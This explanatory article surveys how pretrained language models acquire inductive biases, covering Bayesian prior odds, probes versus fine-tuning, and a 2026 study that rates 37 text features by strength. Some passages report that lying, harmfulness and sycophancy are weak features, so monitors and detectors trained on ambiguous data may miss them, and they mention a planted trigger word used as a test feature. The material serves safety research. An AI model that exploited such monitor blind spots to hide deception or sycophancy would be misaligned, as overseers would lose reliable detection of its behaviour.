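# When and how pretrained language models acquire their inductive biases

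## What an inductive bias is and where a language model could get one

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to choose one rule over another when both fit its training data. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, have such tendencies, and a small labelling task can reveal one. Suppose a researcher shows a model a handful of reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. Sorting by sentiment and sorting by topic both explain every label. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because the sentiment rule labels it 1 and the topic rule labels it 0. When Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave this task to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the answers strongly followed sentiment.

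Any finite set of examples leaves the same gap. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate it with a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", and which meaning the learner adopts depends on something about the learner. Gordon and desJardins, surveying the field in 1995, cite an older definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias anything that leads a learner to pick one rule rather than another, apart from how well the rules fit the examples.

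"Bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner without any bias could not generalize. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, draw on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function at all could have produced the data. Every algorithm therefore does better on some functions than on others, and they equate its inductive bias with the functions it tends to learn from limited data. A bias towards sentiment helps a user sort reviews by sentiment but not by topic.

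A feature is a property of a text that a rule can use, such as its sentiment, its length or the presence of a certain word. A feature bias is an inductive bias towards using one feature rather than another. Ambiguous data are training examples in which two features predict the label equally well. A disambiguating test uses examples in which the two features predict different labels, like the positive restaurant review.

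Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, as the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, specific dataset. During in-context learning, the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and its weights don't change. A researcher can pose the review task either way, by putting a few labelled reviews in the prompt or by fine-tuning on thousands. In both cases, the bias in question is the pretrained model's, and the "training data" are the labelled reviews, not the pretraining corpus.

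### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model represents a feature when its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, carry information about that feature. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the feature from the activations. A feature's extractability is how easily a probe can do this. A model prefers a feature when its answers follow that feature rather than another that fits the examples equally well. A model can represent a feature without preferring it. For example, a probe might read a review's topic from the activations without error, while the model still labels every positive restaurant review by its sentiment.

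A model cannot base its answers on information it lacks. If it gives a surface-level answer on a disambiguating test, it may not represent the deeper feature, or it may represent the feature and not use it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated these two cases with control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the label. If a model passes the controls for both features, its choice on ambiguous data measures preference. Their RoBERTa models needed far less pretraining text to represent grammatical features than to prefer them. A model can therefore acquire a feature well before it acquires a bias toward using it.

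The same gap appears in several experiments outside natural text. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), simple networks first learned both an easy feature and a hard one. New classifiers were then trained on the networks' representations, with labels that depended on both features. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that structural variables can be decoded from the activations of a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) even when the network doesn't use them to produce its output. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes recovered geometric relations that a language model's own answers did not reliably express. Part of this gap came from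 the model's preference for particular answer tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), but correcting for that preference did not close the gap.

Success at the pretraining task also doesn't show which rule a model will apply to a new task. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets until it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not encountered. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational force vectors. Newton's law fits those vectors, but the fine-tuned model's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on the subset of the data.

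Representing a feature and preferring it are distinct, though probably not independent. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's extractability after pretraining, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicts how much the feature influences a model's decisions. How easily one feature can be extracted compared with another may therefore reveal a good deal about which one a model prefers, while merely detecting a feature with a probe reveals little.

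### Bias as prior odds

Bayes' rule gives the idea a precise form. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) puts it, the probability of a hypothesis after some observations depends jointly on its prior plausibility and on its agreement with those observations. For two competing rules it is convenient to work with odds. Write S for the sentiment rule, T for the topic rule and D for the labelled examples:

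$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid T)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the balance between the rules after the examples. It equals the prior odds, the balance before them, times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one rule predicts the labels than the other. On ambiguous data both rules predict every label equally well, so the ratio is 1, and it stays 1 whether there are ten examples or ten thousand. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, and the learner's choice reveals its prior. (Strictly, this assumes that the learner treats both rules as equally reliable. If it expected more labelling errors under one of them, even ambiguous examples would tilt the odds.)

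Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the sentiment rule over the topic rule, a probability of 90%. It then sees a counterexample, a positive restaurant review with the label 0. Suppose also that under either rule a label is correct three times in four. The topic rule then gives this label a probability of 3/4 and the sentiment rule 1/4, so the counterexample favours topic 3 to 1 and cuts the odds for sentiment to 3 to 1. A second counterexample makes the odds even, and a third makes them 1 to 3, so the model now favours topic. If the rules allowed no errors, one counterexample would be enough to reverse the choice.

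Purely ambiguous data can't show how strong a bias is if the model always gives its most probable answer. Such a model will follow sentiment whether the prior odds are 9 to 1 or 900 to 1. Counterexamples can distinguish these priors because, by the same arithmetic, it takes seven to reverse the stronger one and only three to reverse the weaker. Experimenters can therefore measure the strength of a bias by mixing in counterexamples until the model switches rules.

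Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) apply the same equation to prompts in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Pretraining supplies the concepts and their prior odds, and examples in the prompt supply evidence. In their model, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes a similar assumption and adds that a more complex hypothesis starts with lower odds. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of counterexamples, the model in the example above would need four instead of two to reach even odds.

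Coin flips allow a direct check, because the correct Bayesian answer is known at every step. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on following requests, generally kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different figure. Showing the models actual flips did move their estimates, roughly in line with Bayes' rule, though older flips counted for less. Most of the remaining error came from the starting bias. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave flips one at a time to seven instruction-tuned models and found that the smaller ones often updated too little, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. Some of the deviation, especially in small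 models, came from delivering the flips over many turns of conversation instead of in a single prompt, so the two studies conflict less than they seem.

Gupta and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming the models are Bayesian, and the equation does not depend on that claim. It only separates the learner's prior bias from the effect of the examples. It does not predict that three counterexamples will change any particular model's output.

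### Three places the prior could come from

The equation doesn't show where the prior odds come from, and Si and colleagues reached no conclusion about how pretraining produces the biases they measured. There are three possible sources.

A language model could get a bias from its architecture, its initialization (the random starting weights) or its optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts those weights), all of which are in place before it processes any text. Evidence for this source would be a bias that appears without pretraining, or one that changes when researchers change the network's design but keep the data fixed. McCoy and colleagues trained small networks of different designs on the same ambiguous grammatical data, and the different designs learned different rules. In some cases, so did copies of one design that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices of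 a training run. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that randomly initialized transformers already favour some tokens over others, and that traces of this survive training. Favouring a token is much cruder than favouring sentiment over topic, but the finding rules out the idea that an untrained network has no biases. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports something closer to a feature bias. When two features were equally predictive, the networks in its experiments favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network.

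If a bias changes when researchers change the pretraining text and keep the rest of the training the same, that is good evidence that it comes from the corpus. A bias that is absent at the start and grows during pretraining is weaker evidence, because more pretraining usually means more optimizer steps as well as more text, and some preferences might emerge late on almost any corpus. A series of checkpoints can show when a bias appeared, but not what in the text produced it or whether the text mattered at all.

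**The prompt.** If a model's preference changes with the prompt while its weights stay the same, the prompt is responsible for the change. In the Bayesian picture, labels on perfectly ambiguous examples cannot change the preference, because their likelihood ratio is 1. Other parts of the prompt can, such as a written instruction or the use of "positive" and "negative" as labels instead of 1 and 0, which hints at the intended rule. Si and colleagues found that such changes worked best where the model had little bias or already favoured the intended rule. Unambiguous examples can also change a preference. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 favoured functions whose output rises with their input, until demonstrations in the prompt shifted that preference. In fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples take the prompt's place.

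These sources act in sequence, which makes them hard to separate afterwards. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) applies the odds form to training, with a prior that reflects how readily the network and its training procedure implement each solution. Extending this to the review task suggests that the odds at the end of pretraining become the prior odds for the prompt. A model would finish pretraining with odds of 9 to 1 for sentiment if its design favoured topic 3 to 1 and its corpus favoured sentiment 27 to 1, or if its design was neutral and its corpus favoured sentiment 9 to 1. No test on the finished model alone could distinguish these two histories.

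### Why the origin matters for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning data are often unintentionally ambiguous. The 2026 study *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* fine-tuned a model to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model had learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose. The study describes how the same problem could undermine a detector for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. If every sycophantic reply in the training data answers a user who is visibly seeking validation, the detector may learn to recognize such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents a case in which a trained model rebutted statements because of some feature of the prompt, not because it had information that they were false.

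Ordinary testing will not catch such errors if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, because both rules then score equally well. To predict what the model will do on new inputs, we need to know its bias, and the origin of that bias determines where else this knowledge applies. A bias from the architecture should recur in other models of the same design, whatever text they learn from. A bias from the corpus may differ between two models with the same design, or between two checkpoints of one model, and a developer might alter it by editing the training text. If the bias comes from the prompt, a new prompt can remove it.

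Even a well-understood pretraining bias may poorly predict how a model will generalize on a new task that has little in common with the old ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines this by fine-tuning a transformer on modular multiplication, in which results wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus. Of the nine moduli used, some had appeared in pretraining, some shared prime factors with those, and some shared none. The network can reuse existing features in the first two cases. In the third, it may have to learn new ones, and testing the pretrained model is less useful for predicting which rule those features will support.

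## Tests of feature bias in finished models

A single disambiguating test on a finished model compares two features, and a large set of these tests can show whether the model's biases form a consistent ranking. The feature-strength study of August 2026, which includes the experiment with Spanish code and English prose, ran 1,326 such tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

### One strength per feature

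The author chose 37 features, each with two possible values. Some are surface features, such as the text's language, its density of numbers or whether it is all in capitals. Others concern style and structure, such as hedging or telling a story. Another group consists of mechanical triggers, including the planted word "walnut" and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. The rest concern content, and several of these matter for AI safety: whether the passage contains a lie, gives harmful advice or flatters the user's mistaken belief.

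Any two features give four kinds of passage, which for language and code are Spanish code, English prose, Spanish prose and English code. In one contest, the classifier trains on Spanish code labeled X and English prose labeled Y, then labels the other two kinds. In the reverse orientation, it trains on English code and Spanish prose. All four kinds could exist for 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and two orientations of each make 1,326 contests. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics so that the topic could not reveal the label, and another Claude model checked that each passage had the intended values of both features.

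Three kinds of classifier learned each task. One was Qwen, with all its weights fine-tuned to answer X or Y. The other two were linear probes on the original model's activations. The averaged probe used the mean activation over the whole passage, and the decision-token probe used the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

The study measures each classifier's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds it gives to one answer over the other. The unit is the nat, and 3 nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the log-odds in favour of feature A's answer in the two held-out kinds of passage. Their mean is the feature difference, and the author found that it approximately equals the difference between two fixed numbers, one for each feature:

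$$d(A,B) = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2} \approx s_A - s_B$$

The number $s_A$ is the strength of feature A. The gap between two features' strengths predicts the measured difference between them, just as the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts the result of their game. A least-squares fit finds the 37 strengths that best match all the measured differences. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction.

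One contest set emotional tone against lying. A truthful but emotional passage about the human skeleton received the label for emotional text by 10.4 nats. A flat passage about ocean tides, in which every sentence was blatantly false, received the label for unemotional text by 5.6 nats. The two passages average 8 nats in favour of tone, or odds of almost 3,000 to 1.

To test the ratings, the author refitted the strengths without one pair of features and then predicted the result for that pair. The predictions explained 74% of the variance in the feature differences for fine-tuning and 85% for probes. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Cycles were also rare. When a classifier preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 98.4% of cases after fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes, compared with 50% expected by chance.

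The Bayesian picture predicts this regularity. If a model gave every rule a prior weight proportional to $e^{s}$, the prior odds between any two rules would be $e^{s_A-s_B}$, and the odds would multiply, so 4 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C would make 12 to 1 for A over C. The experiments with counterexamples also fit this picture, in which adding ambiguous examples should not change the odds. For both probes and fine-tuning, the outcome depended on the number of counterexamples in the training data, not their fraction. However, the strengths are not literally log prior odds. Longer training usually makes a classifier more confident, which increases the magnitude of the log-odds without changing the feature it follows, and probes and fine-tuning give different strengths for the same model.

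Leetspeak and language, which both run through a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which the author considers a particular concern for safety monitoring. The pattern largely held in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, although every safety-related feature gained strength there under fine-tuning, and harmfulness gained the most.

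Counterexamples help, but they do not always correct the bias. Suppose the developer wants a code detector and adds English code, labelled as code, to the Spanish code and English prose. The training data then lacks only Spanish prose. Across all 663 pairs, adding a third kind of passage usually moved the classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier labelled the fourth kind correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically where the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most of these failures involved lying and the other safety-related behaviours.

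The ranking also held in other models. On 100 pairs, the probe rankings from Qwen3-1.7B were almost identical to those from two larger Qwen3 models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which learned from a different corpus. The rank correlations were 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.92 with Qwen3-8B, 0.87 with OLMo, 0.86 with Llama and 0.82 with Qwen3-32B. The lowest correlation was with a model from the same family, so shared family does not obviously explain the agreement, though the uncertainty around each figure is wide.

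A human designed the study's experiments, but the coding assistant Claude Code and an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The main worry is an error in generating the passages, which the author only spot-checked. Such an error would be hard to notice from the results, because every model received the same passages and would probably respond to the same flaw. An isolated bug in the analysis seems less of a threat to the central finding, because it would have to produce a consistent ranking across hundreds of pairs.

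### Why larger activation differences win

For the averaged probe, a feature's strength depends almost entirely on how far the feature moves the activations. Simple algebra explains why. Take a linear model with two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each equal to +1 or −1. Feature 1 enters the input with scale $a_1$ and feature 2 with scale $a_2$, so the output is

$$f = w_1 a_1 z_1 + w_2 a_2 z_2$$

Both weights start at zero. On ambiguous data both features equal the label $y$, which is also +1 or −1. Gradient descent on the squared error then changes the weights at each step by

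$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\, y(y-f)\, a_1, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\, y(y-f)\, a_2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The two updates differ only in the last factor, so the weights always stay in the ratio $a_1 : a_2$. Each feature contributes its weight times its scale to the output, and the contributions therefore stay in the ratio $a_1^2 : a_2^2$. Training ends when they add up to 1, which gives

$$w_i a_i = \frac{a_i^2}{a_1^2+a_2^2}$$

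With scales of 3 and 1, the final weights are 0.3 and 0.1 and the contributions are 0.9 and 0.1. On a disambiguating example with $z_1 = +1$ and $z_2 = -1$, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows feature 1. With scales of 1.1 and 1, the model would still follow feature 1, but the output would be only about 0.1. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit every training label equally well without using feature 1, but gradient descent from zero never reaches them. More training on the same data does not change the weights, because the error is already zero.

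A passage's averaged activations have thousands of dimensions, but the argument carries over. Suppose that feature 1 shifts the activations by a vector $+\mathbf{d}_1$ or $-\mathbf{d}_1$ from some baseline and feature 2 by $\pm\mathbf{d}_2$. The two training classes then differ along the direction $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$, and a strongly regularized probe, one that training holds to small weights, points approximately that way. A held-out passage in which the features disagree lies at $\mathbf{d}_1-\mathbf{d}_2$ from the baseline, and its score is

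$$(\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{d}_1-\mathbf{d}_2) = \lVert\mathbf{d}_1\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{d}_2\rVert^2$$

The mixed terms cancel, leaving one number for the first feature minus one number for the second. This is the same form as the chess-like ratings, so for probes, a single strength per feature follows from the geometry of the activations. The formula is only approximate in practice, because real features do not simply add up and averaging discards token order.

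A theorem by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, leads to the same numbers. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how a very wide network learns. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. For a linear network and their two-feature data, only one eigenfunction has a nonzero eigenvalue. When the features are equally predictive and have scales of 3 and 1, that eigenfunction is 0.9 times feature 1 plus 0.1 times feature 2.

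Hermann and colleagues nevertheless prove that linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, do. The apparent contradiction arises because they measure how much the shape of the learned function changes when the scale of a feature changes slightly, with the eigenfunctions held fixed. A linear network has only one eigenfunction, so its output can grow or shrink but not change shape, and the measure is zero by construction. Their experiments also used different data, in which each feature predicted the label with at most 90% accuracy. One linear classifier was therefore best, and a linear model could reach it by giving a small feature a large weight. On perfectly ambiguous data, no classifier is best, and the scale of the features determines which one the model relies on. In the same experiments, nonlinear networks were biased towards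 the more available feature even when it was less predictive.

Scale also affects the order of learning. The error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ over training time $t$. If one eigenvalue is nine times another, the faster pattern has only 0.2% of its error left when the slower one still has half. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that frequency in the training data can have the same effect as scale. They consider a linear network whose examples form clusters, most of which share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but not new ones. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. If the examples within a cluster vary, the shortcut also keeps more influence after training converges. For clusters whose centres are at right angles and at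 distance 1 from the origin, the final weight of a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data is $\pi/(v+\pi)$, where $v$ is the average variance. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster holding 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82 and one holding 5% gets 0.33. Without any variance, both would get 1. A network trained on data with a few counterexamples may therefore still rely on the shortcut in new cases, even if it has fitted every counterexample.

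### Where fine-tuning departs from the linear account

The derivation assumes that the features keep their scales during training, which is true for a probe because it reads fixed activations. Fine-tuning changes the activations, and the feature-strength study found that activations predict the outcome of fine-tuning much less well than that of a probe. The rank correlation between averaged-probe strength and fine-tuning strength was 0.63 across the 37 features, compared with 0.87 on an earlier list of 21. Most of the disagreement came from the features added later, the mechanical triggers and the safety-related behaviours. Many triggers affected the fine-tuned model far more than their small trace in the averaged activations would suggest.

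Attention may account for part of the gap. A transformer can pick out one unusual token and carry information about it to the point where it answers, whereas averaging over the passage dilutes that token. Consistent with this, activation differences at the decision token had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the averaged differences. In three other models, decision-token probes recovered the fine-tuning ranking at 0.86 to 0.89. The linear account may therefore describe fine-tuning fairly well when activations are measured at the decision token, but the author could not identify the exact cause of the difference.

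The formula does not account for several other results. It implies that switching which values of two features appear together should not change which feature is learned, since the mixed terms cancel either way. This held for probes, with few exceptions, but not always for the fine-tuned model. The model learned mood when confident, happy passages were contrasted with hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when confident, sad passages were contrasted with hedged, happy ones. Such changes in the learned feature usually involved features with correlated activations, though not every correlated pair produced one. Fine-tuning was also unstable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these runs ended with a model that gave the same label to nearly every passage, and repeating a run on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

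Fine-tuning also responds to changes that barely affect a probe. Making the losing feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence of a lying passage into a gross falsehood, shifted the fine-tuned model towards that feature by 3.7 nats on average and the probe by 0.22. Naming the intended feature in the prompt ("classify the passage by how many numeric figures it uses") moved the fine-tuned model in the right direction in most cases but hardly changed the activations over the passage. A developer who wants a classifier for a weak feature therefore has more ways to correct it with fine-tuning than with a probe.

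The ranking of features by probe depends on the layer. The language of a passage was a strong feature in the early layers, much weaker in the middle ones and strongest near the end. The feature for whether a passage argued for a position showed the opposite pattern. A feature's strength in "the model" therefore means its strength at a given layer and under a given training method.

### Extractability as a predictor

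Before the 2026 ratings, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested quantitatively whether easily read features decide what fine-tuning learns, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the model's activations. The message is short when a probe learns the feature from a few examples, because the probe can then predict the remaining values and fewer have to be sent in full. Unlike final accuracy, description length can distinguish between two features that a probe eventually reads perfectly.

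Their tasks contained a target feature, which always matched the label, and a spurious feature, which matched it only part of the time. The training data included a varying share of counterexamples, texts with the spurious feature but not the target. They predicted that a model would need fewer counterexamples to learn to use the target the more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature.

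The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about equally easy to detect, the network needed almost no counterexamples to stop making errors. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network failed even with strong evidence against the spurious feature. These experiments used no natural text, so features can differ in extractability, and a network's bias can follow those differences, without training on a text corpus.

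The main experiments tested pretrained language models on grammatical judgements. In one task, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Across 20 such pairs of features, the rank correlation between relative extractability and performance was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. When the target feature was much easier to extract, a model often relied on it even without counterexamples.

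For comparison, Lovering and colleagues trained an LSTM on GloVe vectors, which are fixed representations of single words derived from counts of which words occur together. The correlation was only 0.14, and for most pairs half of the training examples had to be counterexamples, however extractable the features were. This suggests that the language models' more useful biases came from having a pretrained network or from the transformer architecture. The LSTM had neither, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. Lovering and colleagues also note that the correlations do not establish that extractability causes the preference. A direct test would make one feature more extractable, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's preference shifts toward it.

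*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* extends the test to reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for its output rather than being shown a correct answer. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if a target feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. When training included no counterexamples, the model received more reward on disambiguating prompts in tasks with more extractable targets. It stopped relying on the spurious feature with 5% counterexamples in the rating task, but only with 50% in a task whose target depended on counting spaces.

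In this extension, more counterexamples did not consistently improve results on prompts that contained the target feature without the spurious one, a combination absent from training. In the space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples led the model to write negative text almost regardless of the prompt. The experimenters also discarded runs that had not reached a good policy, and they used only GPT-2, a model from 2019. Despite these limits, the study supports the view that a bias towards extractable features does not depend on the model receiving explicit labels.

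### What prompts add

Because in-context learning leaves the weights alone, a preference that appears in a prompt can't be a side effect of fine-tuning on the task. The early evidence comes from Si and colleagues, who tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023: Davinci, the base model, and Text-Davinci-002, which had also gone through instruction tuning. Each prompt contained 16 ambiguous examples, eight for each label, with the neutral labels 0 and 1. The experimenters used three random sets of examples per task and tested each model on 1,200 disambiguating texts. They report the percentage of answers that follow each feature. (The linguistic bias score, common in work on models with different amounts of pretraining text, puts such a comparison on a scale from −1 to +1.)

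The table shows how often each version followed the first feature named. The last two columns give this percentage after Si and colleagues replaced eight of the 16 examples with counterexamples that supported the other feature.

| Features in conflict | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, 8 counterexamples | Instruction-tuned, 8 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or topic | 56.1 | 92.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
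| Sentiment or final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 | 73.1 | 98.0 |
| Entailment or genre | 11.5 | 65.9 | 6.5 | 24.3 |
| Entailment or word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 | 31.1 | 48.1 |
| Answer to a question or its first word | 39.8 | 79.7 | 31.1 | 68.9 |

Only the instruction-tuned version strongly preferred sentiment over topic, while the base model had close to no preference. The two versions differed more on tasks with pairs of sentences. When the models could sort examples either by whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or by whether the text comes from a government document (genre), the base model sorted by genre almost nine times in ten, while the tuned model favoured entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. But the two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole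 difference.

Some of the base model's apparent preferences probably reflect a lack of ability. When the examples clearly supported entailment, with eight counterexamples against the other feature, the base model followed entailment in only 53% of cases on average, little better than chance, while the tuned model reached 78%. A model that can barely judge entailment from a prompt will tend to use the genre instead, even without a prior preference for it. Ability also matters in a task on toxic comments, where neither version showed a clear preference. The base model reached only 51% when the examples clearly supported toxicity, so its even split between toxicity and other features is weak evidence that it had no prior preference between them.

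The counterexamples also separate biases that look about equally strong on ambiguous prompts. The tuned model followed sentiment in 92% of cases against topic and in 99% against punctuation. Eight counterexamples reversed the first preference completely and left the second almost untouched. This may mean that the prior odds against punctuation were far longer. It may also mean that the model has trouble recognizing a rule about the final punctuation mark, as Si and colleagues suspect for word overlap. Explaining each label in the prompt brought the tuned model to an even split between sentiment and punctuation, so it was not entirely blind to the rule. (Flipped labels, with which other researchers have tested models at successive checkpoints, set a prompt against a model's prior even more bluntly.)

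The feature-strength study compared three methods of ranking features on one model, Qwen3-1.7B. The ranking from ambiguous examples in the prompt had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning, as did the ranking from the averaged probe. The order of the features is therefore roughly the same whether the experimenter changes all the weights, none of them, or only those of an external classifier. All three methods use the same pretrained model and passages, so the common part of the ranking must come from these. But the prompt result is based on only 32 pairs, its margins were about six times smaller than with fine-tuning, and a model of this size can hardly classify from a prompt at all.

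*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of learning on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an explicit grammar. Because the experimenters write the grammar, they know exactly which strings belong and can give both methods the same information. The two methods had similar inductive biases, but the biases became less similar as both methods learned the language better from more examples. The similarity with few examples fits the Bayesian picture, in which the prior matters most when evidence is scarce. Fine-tuning did better on new strings of the same kind as those in training, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning was also more sensitive to which tokens made up the language, even when the grammar rules were the same. A learner that relied only on the abstract rules would not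 be affected by the choice of tokens, so the model's experience with particular tokens probably plays a part.

Prompting and fine-tuning can also lead a model to generalize differently. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models generalized more flexibly overall when the information was in the prompt. After fine-tuning, they sometimes failed to reverse a relation they had learned or to draw a simple logical conclusion from it, although they could manage reversals that formed part of a larger body of knowledge. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included conclusions that the model had drawn in context. These tests concern what a model infers from facts, not which of two features it picks, so they don't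 contradict the ranking of features that the two methods share. But they show that a bias measured in a prompt may not predict what the same model will do after fine-tuning.

In-context learning can also reveal biases about numbers. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* gave three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for the value at a new point. The functions came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, with a known degree of smoothness. The experimenters then calculated how probable the models' answers would be if the functions were assumed to be smooth or rough. For functions of one variable, all three models' answers were most probable under the roughest assumption, even when the true function was smooth. People, by contrast, tend to expect smooth functions.

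Much of this apparent preference for rough functions may come from the measurement. A rough process allows a wider range of values at each new point, so it assigns a reasonable probability to almost any answer. When the experimenters applied the same analysis to a learner that did assume smooth functions, it also appeared to favour rough ones. After they corrected for this effect, the models' answers sometimes fitted smooth functions better. The answers still suggested a preference for functions that vary over short distances, which is the more secure finding. With three or four input variables, the smoothest assumption fitted best instead, but the experimenters did not report whether this held after the correction. They name the attention mechanism and the pretraining data as possible causes, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

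### What a finished model cannot reveal

The agreement between Qwen, Llama and OLMo doesn't establish where the ranking comes from, because it has at least three possible explanations: similar training corpora, the transformer architecture, and the shared objective of predicting the next token. OLMo's corpus is not Qwen's, but large collections of web text are similar in many ways, and in all of them sentences in different languages appear separately. If the architecture favours features that mark every token, each of these models would rank language highly whatever text it was trained on.

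The third possibility is that the ranking comes from the passages themselves. Leetspeak changes the spelling of nearly every word, while a lie may use the same vocabulary as the truth, so almost any learner would find leetspeak easier. A crude predictor based only on which words occur in the passages picked the winner in about 67% of contests, well above chance but far below the 92% or more that the strengths achieved. The author attributes its success to pairs such as Spanish and English, which have different vocabularies. Differences in length, topic and layout predicted the winner barely better than chance, or no better at all. The words in the passages therefore explain part of the ranking, and simple flaws in the test material probably do not explain the rest.

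To distinguish among the three explanations, researchers need to test a network of the same design without pretraining, or one trained on a deliberately altered corpus. If a sixth transformer trained on web text produced the same ranking from the same passages, all three would remain as plausible as before.

Testing a finished model also can't show when it acquired its bias. Qwen3-1.7B would have the same log-odds on Spanish prose whether it began to favour language over code in the first hours of pretraining or only near the end.

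## What the architecture supplies without a corpus

A transformer with random weights has processed no text, so any regular preference in its output comes from its design or from the random draw of its weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* fed such networks sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each ranked first. A network without preferences would have spread its choices almost evenly across the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but a small version of GPT-2 chose one token 58.5 times as often as the most common token appeared in a purely random sample.

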